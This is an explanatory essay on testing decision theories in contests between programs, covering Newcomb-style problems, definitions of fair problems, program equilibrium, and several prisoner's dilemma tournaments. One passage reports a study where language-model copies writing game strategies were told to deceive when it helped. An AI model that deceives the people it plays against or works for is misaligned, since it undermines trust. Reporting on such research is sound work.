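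Schwarz uses the example against the suggestion that people commit in advance to one-boxing in case they ever meet Newcomb's problem. He agrees that someone who knows she is about to face the problem, and can bind herself before the prediction, should do so. But he denies that anyone can recommend the general commitment without knowing which of the two problems is more common. An entrant makes such a general commitment when she submits a program, and w specifies how common each problem is in the tournament.

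If the organiser publishes w, a UDT-like entry can work out that its answer in Newcomb's problem also fixes its payment in the companion, and so take one box when w is above ½ and two when w is below. It then shares first place at every value of w. Under the 2012 rules, however, entrants don't know the problems in advance, so such an entry would have to contain a guess at w, and its score would partly depend on how good that guess was.

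The organiser would also have to fix the list of problems and the weights before she opened the submissions. If she picked the problems after reading the entries, she could choose the winner by setting w on one side of ½ or the other. A participant in the original discussion told a story about paper, scissors, stone in which a player sees that her opponent chose paper 35 times in 100 games, stone 32 times and scissors 33 times, and decides always to play scissors. She would have won 35 of those games and lost 32, but the opponent soon notices and switches to stone. An organiser who had already read the entries would be in the opponent's position.

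### Weights taken from life

*How can we compare decision theories?* suggests basing the weights on which problems people are likely to face, but people disagree about which those are. One commenter said that if he ever believed he was facing Newcomb's problem, he would suspect a hoax. He thought it might be right to adopt a theory that does badly there and better on more common problems. Another replied that uncertain versions of Newcomb's problem are common, because people constantly base their treatment of others on what they expect those others to do. In his view, a theory that handles those cases well will also recommend one-boxing in the extreme case where the predictor is reliable.

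A commenter on Schwarz's post argued similarly that people often judge someone's character when deciding whether to give her money or power, so a trustworthy person does well by passing up some possible gains, and demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. The reply was that this may oversimplify what people want. People also care about their integrity, their reputation and the person they are dealing with, so someone who would feel bad about a betrayal may have nothing to gain by it under any of the theories.

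Even an agreed count of cases would not be enough, because the stakes can differ. If one-boxers gain G more than two-boxers in each Newcomb-like case, and two-boxers gain H more in each revenge-like case, one-boxers come out ahead when

w × G > (1 − w) × H

Revenge could be a hundred times rarer than Newcomb's problem and still favour two-boxers overall if its stakes were two hundred times higher.

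### Admitting only fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory can outperform all others in every setting. They give the example of a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, or only to people who follow EDT. They therefore propose comparing theories on "fair" problems, which they informally define as those where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They claim that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT across all such problems.

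*Problematic Problems for TDT*, another LessWrong post, has a nearly identical definition. The reward must depend only on what the agent actually chooses in the problem, not on how she arrives at the choice or what she chooses in other problems. In the contest's scoring formula, this means two entries that make the same choice in problem e must receive the same payoff u(e, p).

| Problem | What the payoff depends on | Fair by these definitions? |
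|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The choice in this problem, and a forecast of it | Yes |
| Envelope for those who do not use theory A | The theory | No |
| Envelope for a simulated choice | The choice in a different problem | No |
| Newcomb's Revenge | The choice in a different problem | No |

The two definitions therefore exclude both envelope constructions. They also determine the winner of the two-problem contest, because removing the companion sets w to 1 and the one-boxer then wins by $999,000.

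Schwarz doesn't accept this. He sees no reason to call his demon less fair than Newcomb's predictor, since the predictor rewards a disposition to one-box just as the demon rewards a disposition to two-box. (Some philosophers say that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair to CDT.) But an entry that reads the rules of Newcomb's problem can earn the million by its answer to them. An entry that reads the rules of Newcomb's Revenge can't affect the million, because that depends on its answer to a different problem. This difference may not justify leaving Newcomb's Revenge out, since an agent who met the demon would lose just as much money.

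The definitions also depend on where one problem ends and the next begins. An organiser could present Newcomb's problem and its revenge as a single problem with two stages, and describe both stages to the entries at the start. The payoff would then depend only on what the entry does within that one problem, so the combined problem would pass. A stricter organiser might treat each input as a separate problem, but this would exclude some problems that Yudkowsky and Soares want to keep. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, someone who finds the large box empty is poorer because of what she would have done had she found it full.

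### Fair problems that TDT loses

*Problematic Problems for TDT* argues that some problems satisfy the definition and still put one theory at a disadvantage. It begins with a plainly unfair case, Discrimination, in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for any agent running TDT and puts $1,000,000 in it for all other agents. The post then looks for cases that have a similar effect even though the predictor never checks which theory the agent uses.

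In the first problem, the predictor offers the usual two boxes and explains how it filled them. Before the agent arrived, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and left the opaque box empty if the simulated agent took both. The predictor does not reveal which choice the simulated agent made.

A real TDT agent treats her choice and the simulated one as results of the same computation, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT or EDT agent can follow that reasoning and conclude that the opaque box is full. Because her own choice has no connection with the simulation, she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the transparent box held just under $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, she would win nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

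The second case has ten boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. The agent may take only one. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box she was least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there was a tie. A TDT agent's chance of winning is therefore the lowest probability she gives to taking any box, which cannot exceed one in ten. Her best strategy is to take each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and she averages $100,000. An agent that doesn't use TDT can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000. With 1,000 boxes, the TDT agent would average $1,000.

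Both problems are fair by the post's definition because anyone who takes the same boxes gets the same money. Some commenters replied that the agents still do not face the same problem. Every agent except the TDT agent knows she is not the simulated agent, and the TDT agent lacks this information only because of the theory she follows. Another commenter agreed that this was unfair but said Yudkowsky's definition of fairness did not cover it.

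Another reply was that TDT could escape with a trivial change. Two copies of a TDT program, Alice and Bob, could differ only in a code comment giving the program's name. If the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice, Alice has to take one box, but Bob can detect that the simulated code was not his, so he takes both. A program that relies on such details might also fail to cooperate with its near-copies in the prisoner's dilemma, as Howard's MIRROR does when someone adds a space. The commenter who proposed Alice and Bob thought a good program could avoid this. In the prisoner's dilemma, each faces an opponent that is identical except for the name, so their positions are symmetrical and they can both cooperate. In the predictor's problem, their positions differ because only Alice is shown her own code.

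Even so, Bob has not solved the problem in general. The predictor could simulate Bob next time, and then Alice would win the extra $1,000. It could also tell Bob that the simulated program follows TDT without showing him the comment that distinguishes it from his own.

A further variant removes the suspicion that the predictor has singled out TDT. The predictor flips a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, each facing this same problem. It fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The CDT agent two-boxes and the TDT agent one-boxes, so the box is full half the time. The TDT agent averages $500,000, and the CDT agent averages $501,000 because it always collects the extra $1,000. The commenter who described the variant mistakenly put the CDT agent's average at $500,500.

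Another commenter denied that CDT really does better here. The table shows the average result an agent would get for each choice her theory might recommend, depending on what the other theory recommends.

| | Other theory one-boxes | Other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Her theory one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Her theory two-boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is worth $499,000 more in either column. The TDT agent has done as well as she could. The CDT agent has passed up $499,000 but still finishes $1,000 ahead, because TDT's one-boxing helps her. CDT therefore ranks first on total winnings, but TDT would rank first if the organiser measured how far each entry fell short of the best result open to it.

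### Can a better definition of fairness help?

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar case in which someone has a copy of Fiona, their imaginary FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow other theories might win. The same method works against any program that makes definite choices. An organiser runs program X on a problem with two options, then pays $1,000 to entries that choose as X does and $1,000,000 to entries that choose the other option. X gets $1,000, while a short program that runs X and does the opposite gets $1,000,000. X could defend itself by flipping a coin, but the organiser can defeat that too, as in the ten-box problem with its rule for ties. The payoff depends only on the choice, so the problem is fair by the definitions above, and every theory loses on some fair problem.

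Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" with a CDT agent's result when the problem instead rewards acting differently from him. In the Newcomb problem with the simulated TDT agent, this means simulating whichever entry is playing. The result is the ordinary Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, where the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 and a CDT agent who treats the forecast as fixed gets $1,000. With the same change, no entry could average more than $100,000 in the ten-box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to make such conversions in a principled way in general. They report that they have not found an intuitively fair problem where FDT loses to a rival, so their claim for FDT relies on intuition about what is fair as well as on the definition.

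*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* studies a version of UDT that searches for proofs about which action leads to which outcome. On any problem where the payoff provably depends only on the action, this version does at least as well as a given rival, provided that its axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival chooses and receives. Its losses on these problems are therefore due to facts it cannot prove, which an organiser could supply as extra axioms. But adding axioms makes a new program, and the organiser could run that program and punish anyone who acts as it does. So the result guarantees a suitable version of UDT for each problem, but not a single version that suits them all.

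### Three familiar problems

Theorists usually compare decision theories on a few standard examples rather than on traps of this kind. Besides Newcomb's problem, the examples often include the smoking lesion, where smoking indicates a disease without causing it.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. An agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because the driver occasionally misjudges her, while one who would not pay loses an average of $990,000.

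In XOR blackmail, an agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A truthful predictor finds out whether it does and may then send her a letter asking for $1,000, though paying would do nothing about the termites. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true ("XOR" in logic): the house is clean and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will refuse.

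The table gives the verdicts of Yudkowsky and Soares and the main disputes about them.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains | Smokes | Whether EDT abstains if the agent can feel her craving |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuses to pay | Refuses to pay | Pays | Whether it is rational to pay once safely in the city |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses to pay | Pays | Refuses to pay | Whether to judge the choice before or after the letter arrives |

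Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the smoking lesion problem. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. An EDT agent could be right to believe in the correlation only if she lived among people who decide differently and didn't know that they do. She would also have to be uncertain about her own desires, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider contrived. They think XOR blackmail is a better test of EDT because the agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

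FDT comes first or ties for first on all three problems. CDT beats EDT on the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail, by at most $1,000 each time, and ties with it on the hitchhiker. If the organiser adds Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, EDT earns $979,000 more than CDT on that problem. The order of the two then depends on how the organiser adds up the results, because CDT wins more problems but EDT wins more money.

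### When scoring starts

The dispute about XOR blackmail is about which rounds the organiser should count. Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. Over all rounds, an agent who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000. If the organiser counts only the rounds in which a letter arrives, the payer loses $1,000 a round, because she receives letters only when her house is clean, and the refuser loses $1,000,000, because she receives them only when her house has termites. EDT pays, so it loses by $990 a round under the first method and wins by $999,000 a round under the second.

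A simpler example has one transparent box that contains either $1 or $100, and the agent may take the money or leave it. The predictor has forecast what she would do on seeing $1. If it expects her to take the dollar, it puts in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If it expects her to leave the dollar, it puts in $100 with 99% probability and $1 otherwise. Everyone takes the $100 when she sees it. The averages are

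Takes the $1: 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99

Leaves the $1: 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99

An FDT agent leaves the dollar, and an EDT or CDT agent takes it. But if scoring starts when the agent looks into the box, leaving the dollar never earns more than taking it. An agent that sees $1 loses $1 by leaving it, and an agent that sees $100 earns $100 under either policy. If an organiser treated "sees $1" and "sees $100" as separate problems with equal weight, the taker would average $50.50 and the leaver $50. The FDT agent's advantage comes entirely from seeing $100 more often, so fixed weights remove that advantage.

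Critics and defenders of FDT have argued about the same point using a problem called Bomb. The agent must take one of two boxes, the left one for free or the right one for $100. A predictor put a bomb in the left box if it expected her to take the right one. It makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, but the agent can see that there is a bomb in the left box. FDT tells her to take it anyway. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that people who take the left box almost never face a bomb, and that in every other case they save $100. Taking the left box therefore scores better over all cases, unless the agent values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars, but it scores worse if scoring starts when she sees the bomb, because she then dies to save $100.

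*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that FDT addresses a different question from CDT and EDT, and that it is odd to compare them as rivals. It proposes calling the subject "commitment theory". On this view, an organiser who scores all runs is testing which commitments earn the most, while one who scores only the runs where the agent sees $1 is testing what to do once no commitment can help. A contest between programs is closer to the first test, because entrants write their code before the predictor fills the box.

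The organiser still has to choose the problems, and her choice is close to being a decision theory itself. A commenter on *Splitting Decision Theories* argued that, in thought experiments generally, it is very hard to say what it means for a procedure to win without already taking a side. He mentioned two principles that seem attractive but contradict each other. One is to ignore outcomes that have become impossible. The other is to act in a way that you would still endorse on reflection, without wishing to change your method of deciding. An agent who sees $1 in the box and follows the first principle takes it, because the $100 is no longer possible. But if she had chosen her method before the predictor made its prediction, she would have chosen one that leaves the dollar.

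## Contests between programs that have been held

No one appears to have held a contest in which CDT, EDT and FDT programs face a Newcomb predictor. The nearest contests used the prisoner's dilemma and let each program read its opponent's source code. They had no separate predictor, but each program could act as one by running its opponent's code before moving.

### Programs that can sustain cooperation

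The standard test of entries in such a game is program equilibrium, a concept that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines it as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people submit programs. If u₁ and u₂ are the two entrants' payoffs, programs p and q form a program equilibrium when

u₁(p, q) ≥ u₁(p′, q) for every permitted program p′

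u₂(p, q) ≥ u₂(p, q′) for every permitted program q′

Every Nash equilibrium of the underlying game is also an equilibrium of the game between programs, because each entrant can submit a program that ignores its input and always makes the equilibrium move. In the prisoner's dilemma, this equilibrium is mutual defection. Equilibria in which both programs cooperate are harder to find.

Howard's MIRROR gives the simplest one:

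```
copy_checker(opponent):
    if opponent's code is identical to mine:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

Two versions of MIRROR don't cooperate if one has an extra space. Caspar Oesterheld, who worked on joint simulation, gives another example in a podcast interview, AXRP's episode 49, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). If one author writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if they differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", their programs defect against each other.

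Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof about what the opponent does:

```
prover(opponent):
    search for a proof that opponent cooperates with prover
    if there is one:
        return "cooperate"
    else:
        return "defect"
```

No opponent can exploit this program as long as its axioms prove only true things, because it cooperates only when its opponent does. Two such programs also cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's, for the same reason as two copies of the full TDT program. If there were a proof that both provers cooperate, both searches would succeed and both would cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

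The two programs can be written quite differently, because the proof concerns what they do. But the prover also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. A stricter version, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. That second proof needs slightly stronger axioms. PrudentBot defects against a program that always defects only because it finds no proof that the program cooperates, and proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that the original axioms are consistent.

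A program can also simulate its opponent and copy the result:

```
grounded_simulator(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return "cooperate"
    otherwise:
        return run(opponent, grounded_simulator)
```

The small probability ε of cooperating outright keeps two of these programs from running each other forever. The chain of runs has an average length of 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%.

The choice of ε also affects the opponent's incentives. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q whenever it meets this program, and randomises separately each time it runs. The simulator then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With Howard's payoffs, the simulator's cooperation is worth 2 points to the opponent, and the opponent gives up 1 point by cooperating itself. Its average is

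1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below one half, this payoff rises with q, so the best reply is to cooperate every time. Two grounded simulators are therefore a program equilibrium when ε ≤ 1/2. At ε = 1%, a constant defector averages 1.02 points against a grounded simulator, while a constant cooperator gets 2.

With Axelrod's payoffs the limit falls to 1/3. A constant defector still gains only when ε exceeds one half, but an opponent that defects occasionally can gain at lower values of ε. At ε = 0.4, an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time averages about 3.01 points, compared with 3 if it always cooperates.

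The table shows what each program does against four kinds of opponent.

| Program | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy checker | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Prover | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Grounded simulator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects, except with probability ε |

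In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an adversary. He credits a 2019 analysis by Oesterheld with showing that grounded simulation, rather than proof, is the robust way to achieve cooperation. But an opponent that can detect the simulation can exploit a program that uses grounded simulation, just as it could exploit a simulating predictor.

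### The 2013 contest

In 2013, Alex Mennen announced on LessWrong a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament with visible source code. He knew of no earlier contest of this kind. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, and every entry played every other entry once. In each match, an entry received its opponent's code but not its own, and had ten seconds to answer. A program that needed its own code had to reconstruct it, as MIRROR does.

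The payoffs were the same as Howard's, with an added third outcome for a program that crashed, ran out of time or returned anything except "C" or "D". Each cell lists the entry's points first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Entry defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Entry fails | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that failed was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected. Mennen intended this rule to remove any reason to fail on purpose or to make an opponent fail. He allowed one entry per person or team and banned copying other entrants' code, which prevented people from submitting a group of identical copy checkers. A participant put up a prize of 0.5 bitcoin, then worth about $50.

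Mennen (2013) reported the results of a tournament with 21 entries in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Each program faced 20 opponents and would have scored 40 if all had cooperated, or 20 if all had defected. Margaret Sy won with 39, ahead of rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three programs ignored their opponent's code and defected at random, Sy's 80% of the time and the other two half the time.

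Glass takes this as evidence that attempts to analyse source code had failed thoroughly. Mennen ran each pairing only once, which weakens that evidence. Three people had submitted functionally identical programs that always cooperated, and these scored 24, 26 and 28. Chance alone produced that 4-point gap, and only 5 points separated first place from fourth.

One commenter ran the whole contest another 100 times, which took a day, and published the averages.

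| Entrant | What the program did | 2013 score and place | Average and place in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with constant cooperators, otherwise waited 9 seconds and defected | 33, joint 7th | 37.08, 1st |
| selbram | Tested and simulated its opponent; defected every time in 2013 | 34, joint 4th | 36.15, 2nd |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39, 1st | 34.95, 3rd |
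| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent and tried to exploit other simulators | 34, joint 4th | 34.37, 4th |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, 50% each | 36, 3rd | 32.48, 6th |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random, 50% each | 38, 2nd | 32.03, 7th |

Random choice did fairly well on average, but the two best programs defected against almost everybody.

Quinn's program exploited the tests that some entrants used to decide whether to cooperate. These tests resembled the one in Mennen's announcement, where an example of a valid entry cooperated if and only if its opponent would cooperate with a certain program that always cooperates. Quinn's program cooperated with constant cooperators to pass such tests, then defected against the programs that had applied them. The prover and the grounded simulator avoid this trap because they examine how the opponent acts toward them, not toward a third program.

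The 9-second wait was meant to make opponents run out of time if they simulated the program more than once. An opponent that ran out of time would score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection, which could improve Quinn's ranking without adding to Quinn's score.

Selbram had wanted to cooperate, and designed the program to imitate its opponent if the opponent could reproduce its own code correctly, a sign that it was actually simulating others. Selbram expected many such opponents. In the original contest, this check never led the program to cooperate, and it scored 34, which is 20 points plus 2 for each of the seven opponents that cooperated with it. Another participant examined the seven and found that five would have cooperated with any program that always defected.

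### How other entries failed

Some failures were programming errors. nshepperd entered a variation on PrudentBot that used simulation instead of proof and was supposed to cooperate if its opponent would cooperate in return. It scored 25 because it crashed whenever it simulated a program that also ran code, since the command for running code behaved differently inside the simulation. HonoreDB's program had faults that appeared on a different computer, so its author hastily cut it down, and it scored 23. Another entrant noticed that their simple program cooperated with a constant defector and defected against itself, but did not bother to change it.

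Other programs worked as intended but were designed for different opponents from the ones they faced. One commenter thought the people who tried hardest had prepared for one another's complicated programs and neglected the simple ones. BloodyShrimp partly agreed, but added that some complex programs had to pass up easy points against simple opponents to deceive complex ones. Several participants said they would have tested for random behaviour if they had expected so much of it.

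Searching an opponent's text for particular words was another unreliable method. The last-placed program cooperated with selbram's because selbram's code contained the word "quine", the usual name for a program that reproduces its own text. In AXRP, Oesterheld recalls that many programs in the early contest relied on checks like this, and he considers the results somewhat nonsensical. He remembers the winner as a program that contained the right words and defected anyway, but the winner, Sy's program, chose at random.

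Nobody in the contest entered a program that searched for proofs about its opponent, although the idea was available. LaVictoire, who co-wrote the paper on proof-based cooperation, traces that paper to a workshop in April 2013, about three months before the contest's deadline. But an entry would have needed a theorem prover that could prove things about itself and the opponent's prover within ten seconds. The grounded simulator was more practical, and a participant had posted a version called MimicBot before the deadline.

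Program equilibrium also gives little guidance about a field like this one. It identifies pairs of programs that neither entrant has a reason to change, but an entrant in 2013 played 20 programs, most of which were not in equilibrium with any program. Against a program that cooperates at random half the time, a grounded simulator with a tiny ε averages 1.5 points, while a constant defector averages 2.

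Several participants also objected that a prize for first place changes the game. Suppose programs A, B, C and D play one another. If A and B cooperate with each other and every other pair defects, A and B share first place with 4 points each. If instead every pair cooperates except A and D, A earns 5 points but finishes behind B and C, which earn 6. An entrant who submitted A and wants the prize would therefore prefer the first result, even though A earns fewer points in it.

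### A repeated version in 2014

A second LessWrong contest the following year gave programs a safe built-in way to simulate their opponents. Matches lasted 100 rounds, and low scorers were eliminated after each round robin. Eleven programs competed, including two by the same entrant, one of which was included by mistake.

The organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times. In 963 runs, three programs named CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot cooperated throughout the final and tied. All three used simulation to find out whether their opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. A fourth program, TatForTit, won 32 runs by defecting just before the end of its matches.

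These results look much more like the cooperation that theorists hoped for, but some of it was due to repetition. A program could retaliate in the next round, as in Axelrod's tournaments, without reading its opponent's code. SimHatingTitForTat, which used no simulation, regularly survived the first round robin and had the second-highest average score in it.

### The Manifold contest

Isaac King ran a contest on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions with play money. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* gives the rules and results. Entrants could submit up to three JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters each, and at least two of the three had to be public. Each program received its own and its opponent's source code, the history of the match and a function for running code. Matches lasted between 1 and 100 games, and King divided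 the points by the number of games. Every program also played itself.

An error, an invalid answer or a delay of more than one second disqualified a program from the entire contest. Of 62 submissions, King removed eight before the start, mostly for interfering with variables outside the program, and another twelve during play. Several of the twelve contained syntax errors. Another was disqualified only because it simulated an opponent that shut down the whole tournament whenever it detected that it was running in a simulation. Any program that simulated this opponent could be disqualified in the same way.

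The remaining 42 programs would have scored 84 each if all had cooperated. They averaged 59.5.

| Program | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Multicore's simulator | 85 | 1st |
| Benjamin Cosman's private entry | 80 | 2nd |
| Daniel Filan's private entry | 76 | 3rd |
| Tit for Tat | 66 | 10th |
| Constant defector | 57 | 26th |
| Constant cooperator | 42 | 42nd |

Multicore's program predicted how its opponent would respond to two defections in a row:

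```
winner(opponent, history):
    now   = run(opponent, history)
    next  = run(opponent, history + one defection by me)
    later = run(opponent, history + two defections by me)
    if now is "cooperate" and next and later are "defect":
        play tit for tat
    else:
        return "defect"
```

The program cooperated with opponents that retaliate, such as Tit for Tat and grim trigger, and defected against those that did not respond to its moves, including the constant cooperator. An extra rule made it cooperate with itself. The program avoided an endless regress without needing an ε because it simulated its opponent playing against Tit for Tat instead of against the program itself.

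King's function for running code differed slightly from the code that ran the real games, so some entries could detect when they were in a simulation. Multicore removed the difference by fitting a compressed copy of the real tournament's code into the 240 characters and using that instead.

Because most entries were public, entrants could prepare responses to particular opponents, and the second- and third-placed programs appear to have contained such responses. Some entrants also submitted "shills", programs that cooperated only with certain named opponents. Multicore's program benefited from four shills that Multicore had not arranged. The entrant roma wrote three of them after working out that the best way to profit was to choose a strong program, help it win and bet on it. Filan says in AXRP that he realised only afterwards that he should have used his spare entries this way.

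Multicore later averaged 100 reruns and found that subtracting the points won from shills would not change the order of the top five. The result is therefore more reliable than the one from 2013, at least for this set of entrants. It supports simulation as a practical method, but the contest, like the one in 2014, rewarded retaliation, which is impossible in a one-shot game.

King planned a sequel with three rounds, in which entrants would see all the programs from one round before writing the next. The first round opened for submissions, according to Manifold, which lists no winner. Under the new rules, entrants were asked not to collude, and each program ran in a sealed environment. A program that failed to answer would get 0 points for that game, and its opponent would get 3. This avoids mass disqualification but brings back the incentive that Mennen had removed, because causing an opponent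 to fail would earn as many points as exploiting a cooperator. Multicore also reported that the new simulation function often ran out of time even on simple programs.

### Language models as readers and authors

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to read 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a program that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time with comments and class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. The models were less accurate on programs that randomise. This task is easier than predicting an opponent in a contest, where the opponent may also be reading the predictor's code. In a second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs for repeated games and revised them over ten rounds after reading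 each other's previous versions. Some copies were told to deceive when it helped, but their programs did not do substantially better than their opponents'.

In Glass's contest, each strategy is a short document in ordinary language rather than code, and a language model reads two documents and decides whether the first player shares a sum equally or takes it all. Of nine strategies, the highest scorer shared if and only if the other would share with it, and the one that always took the money came last. When two players both follow the winning rule, both sharing and both taking are consistent with it. Löb's theorem settles the outcome for the provers, but here it depends on the language model, which had both players share. The payoffs also favoured cooperation. With a sum of 60, being given a share once is worth about five times what a player loses by sharing once. Seven of the nine strategies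 were conditional, so the one that always took could exploit only one other.

### Decision theories and a Newcomb predictor

None of these contests compared CDT, EDT and FDT. Most of the programs followed rules written for the prisoner's dilemma, and Filan observes in AXRP that a copy checker does not calculate expected utility. One participant in 2013 joked that submitting a constant defector makes you a CDT agent. It would be rash to treat a constant defector's score as CDT's score, even though the program makes the move that CDT recommends in a one-shot game. Selbram's program, which behaved like a constant defector, came second in the reruns of the 2013 contest, while an actual constant defector finished in the lower half of the Manifold field.

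Researchers have written decision theories as programs outside contests. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives a short program for EDT in Newcomb's problem. The program considers the possible pairs of action and forecast and discards those in which the forecast is wrong. It then evaluates each action using only the remaining pairs that include it, and chooses the action with the better result, which is one-boxing. The program carries out EDT's calculation correctly, but it has no predictor beyond an assumption that forecasts are accurate, and it does not compete against other programs. Topper compares theories with one another, but in an evolutionary setting without submitted programs.

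The organiser of a Newcomb contest might struggle to get a CDT program from anyone trying to win. Before the 2013 contest, a participant reported asking a few people who take both boxes what they would do if they had to write a program instead, knowing that the predictor would read it before filling the boxes. All of them said they would write a program that takes one box.

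## How the mix of entrants changes the ranking

When entries play one another, the mix of entrants supplies the weights in the contest's scoring formula. If f(q) is the share of the field that runs program q, and u(p, q) is what program p earns on average against q, then p's score is

S(p) = Σ f(q) × u(p, q)

An entrant chooses p, but the shares depend on the other entrants, so a program can move up or down the ranking while its code stays the same. An entry that meets only a Newcomb predictor avoids this because its payoff depends only on its own choice and the forecast.

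A few opponents can affect the ranking much more than the rest. Knight and colleagues found that scores against five of the 63 programs in Axelrod's second tournament account for about 96% of the variation in average scores.

Wolfram's *Games between Programs* (2026) avoids depending on volunteers' programs by running all 22 distinct strategies that a machine with two internal states can follow. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger had the highest average, though it took the lead only after 13 moves, and Tit for Tat ranked far lower. This is still only one possible field of entrants, in which every two-state strategy has equal weight. Wolfram acknowledges that counting machines with identical behaviour separately would slightly change the averages. Nobody has a comparable list of all the programs to include in a tournament of decision theories.

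### Recognition and impostors

Suppose a one-shot prisoner's dilemma pays each player 7 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Entries meet at random in a large field. A share x of them are FDT programs that recognise one another, cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. The rest are CDT programs, which always defect. The averages are

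FDT: 7x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 3x

CDT: 4

The FDT programs average 4.3 points if they are a tenth of the field and 5.5 if they are half of it.

Now let a share m of the field consist of impostors, programs that always defect but that FDT programs mistake for their own kind. The FDT programs lose 3 points in each meeting with an impostor, because they get 1 point instead of 4. The averages become

FDT: 7x + m + 4(1 − x − m) = 4 + 3x − 3m

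Impostors: 10x + 4(1 − x) = 4 + 6x

CDT programs still get 4. The table shows four possible fields.

| FDT share | Impostor share | FDT | Impostors | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 5.5 | – | 4 |
| 40% | 10% | 4.9 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 20% | 20% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4 |

Impostors come first whenever there are any FDT programs to exploit. FDT drops below CDT once the impostors outnumber the FDT programs.

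Impostors succeed when programs judge their opponents by a label that anyone can copy, such as a name or a comment in the code. They fail if each FDT program works out what its opponent will do against it in this game. PrudentBot, a program by Barasz and colleagues, already does this by cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If the FDT programs did the same, an impostor would get 4 points against every opponent, and the FDT average would return to 4 + 3x. This works only if a program has its opponent's real code and enough time to analyse it, and the opponent cannot detect any simulation.

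Even an imperfect check can be enough. Suppose it exposes an impostor with probability d and never rejects a genuine FDT program. The averages are then

FDT: 4 + 3x − 3m(1 − d)

Impostors: 4 + 6x(1 − d)

FDT finishes ahead when d exceeds (x + m)/(2x + m). If impostors are very rare, the check has to catch just over half of them. If they are as common as FDT programs, it has to catch more than two thirds.

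### Cliques, copies and teams

Two groups of entrants could write programs for the same theory but use different labels. Suppose one group supplies 30% of the field, the other supplies 20%, and the remaining half always defects. If each group cooperates only with its own members, the larger group averages 4.9 points and the smaller 4.6. The larger group scores higher only because more people chose its label. If the groups recognised and cooperated with each other, both would average 5.5.

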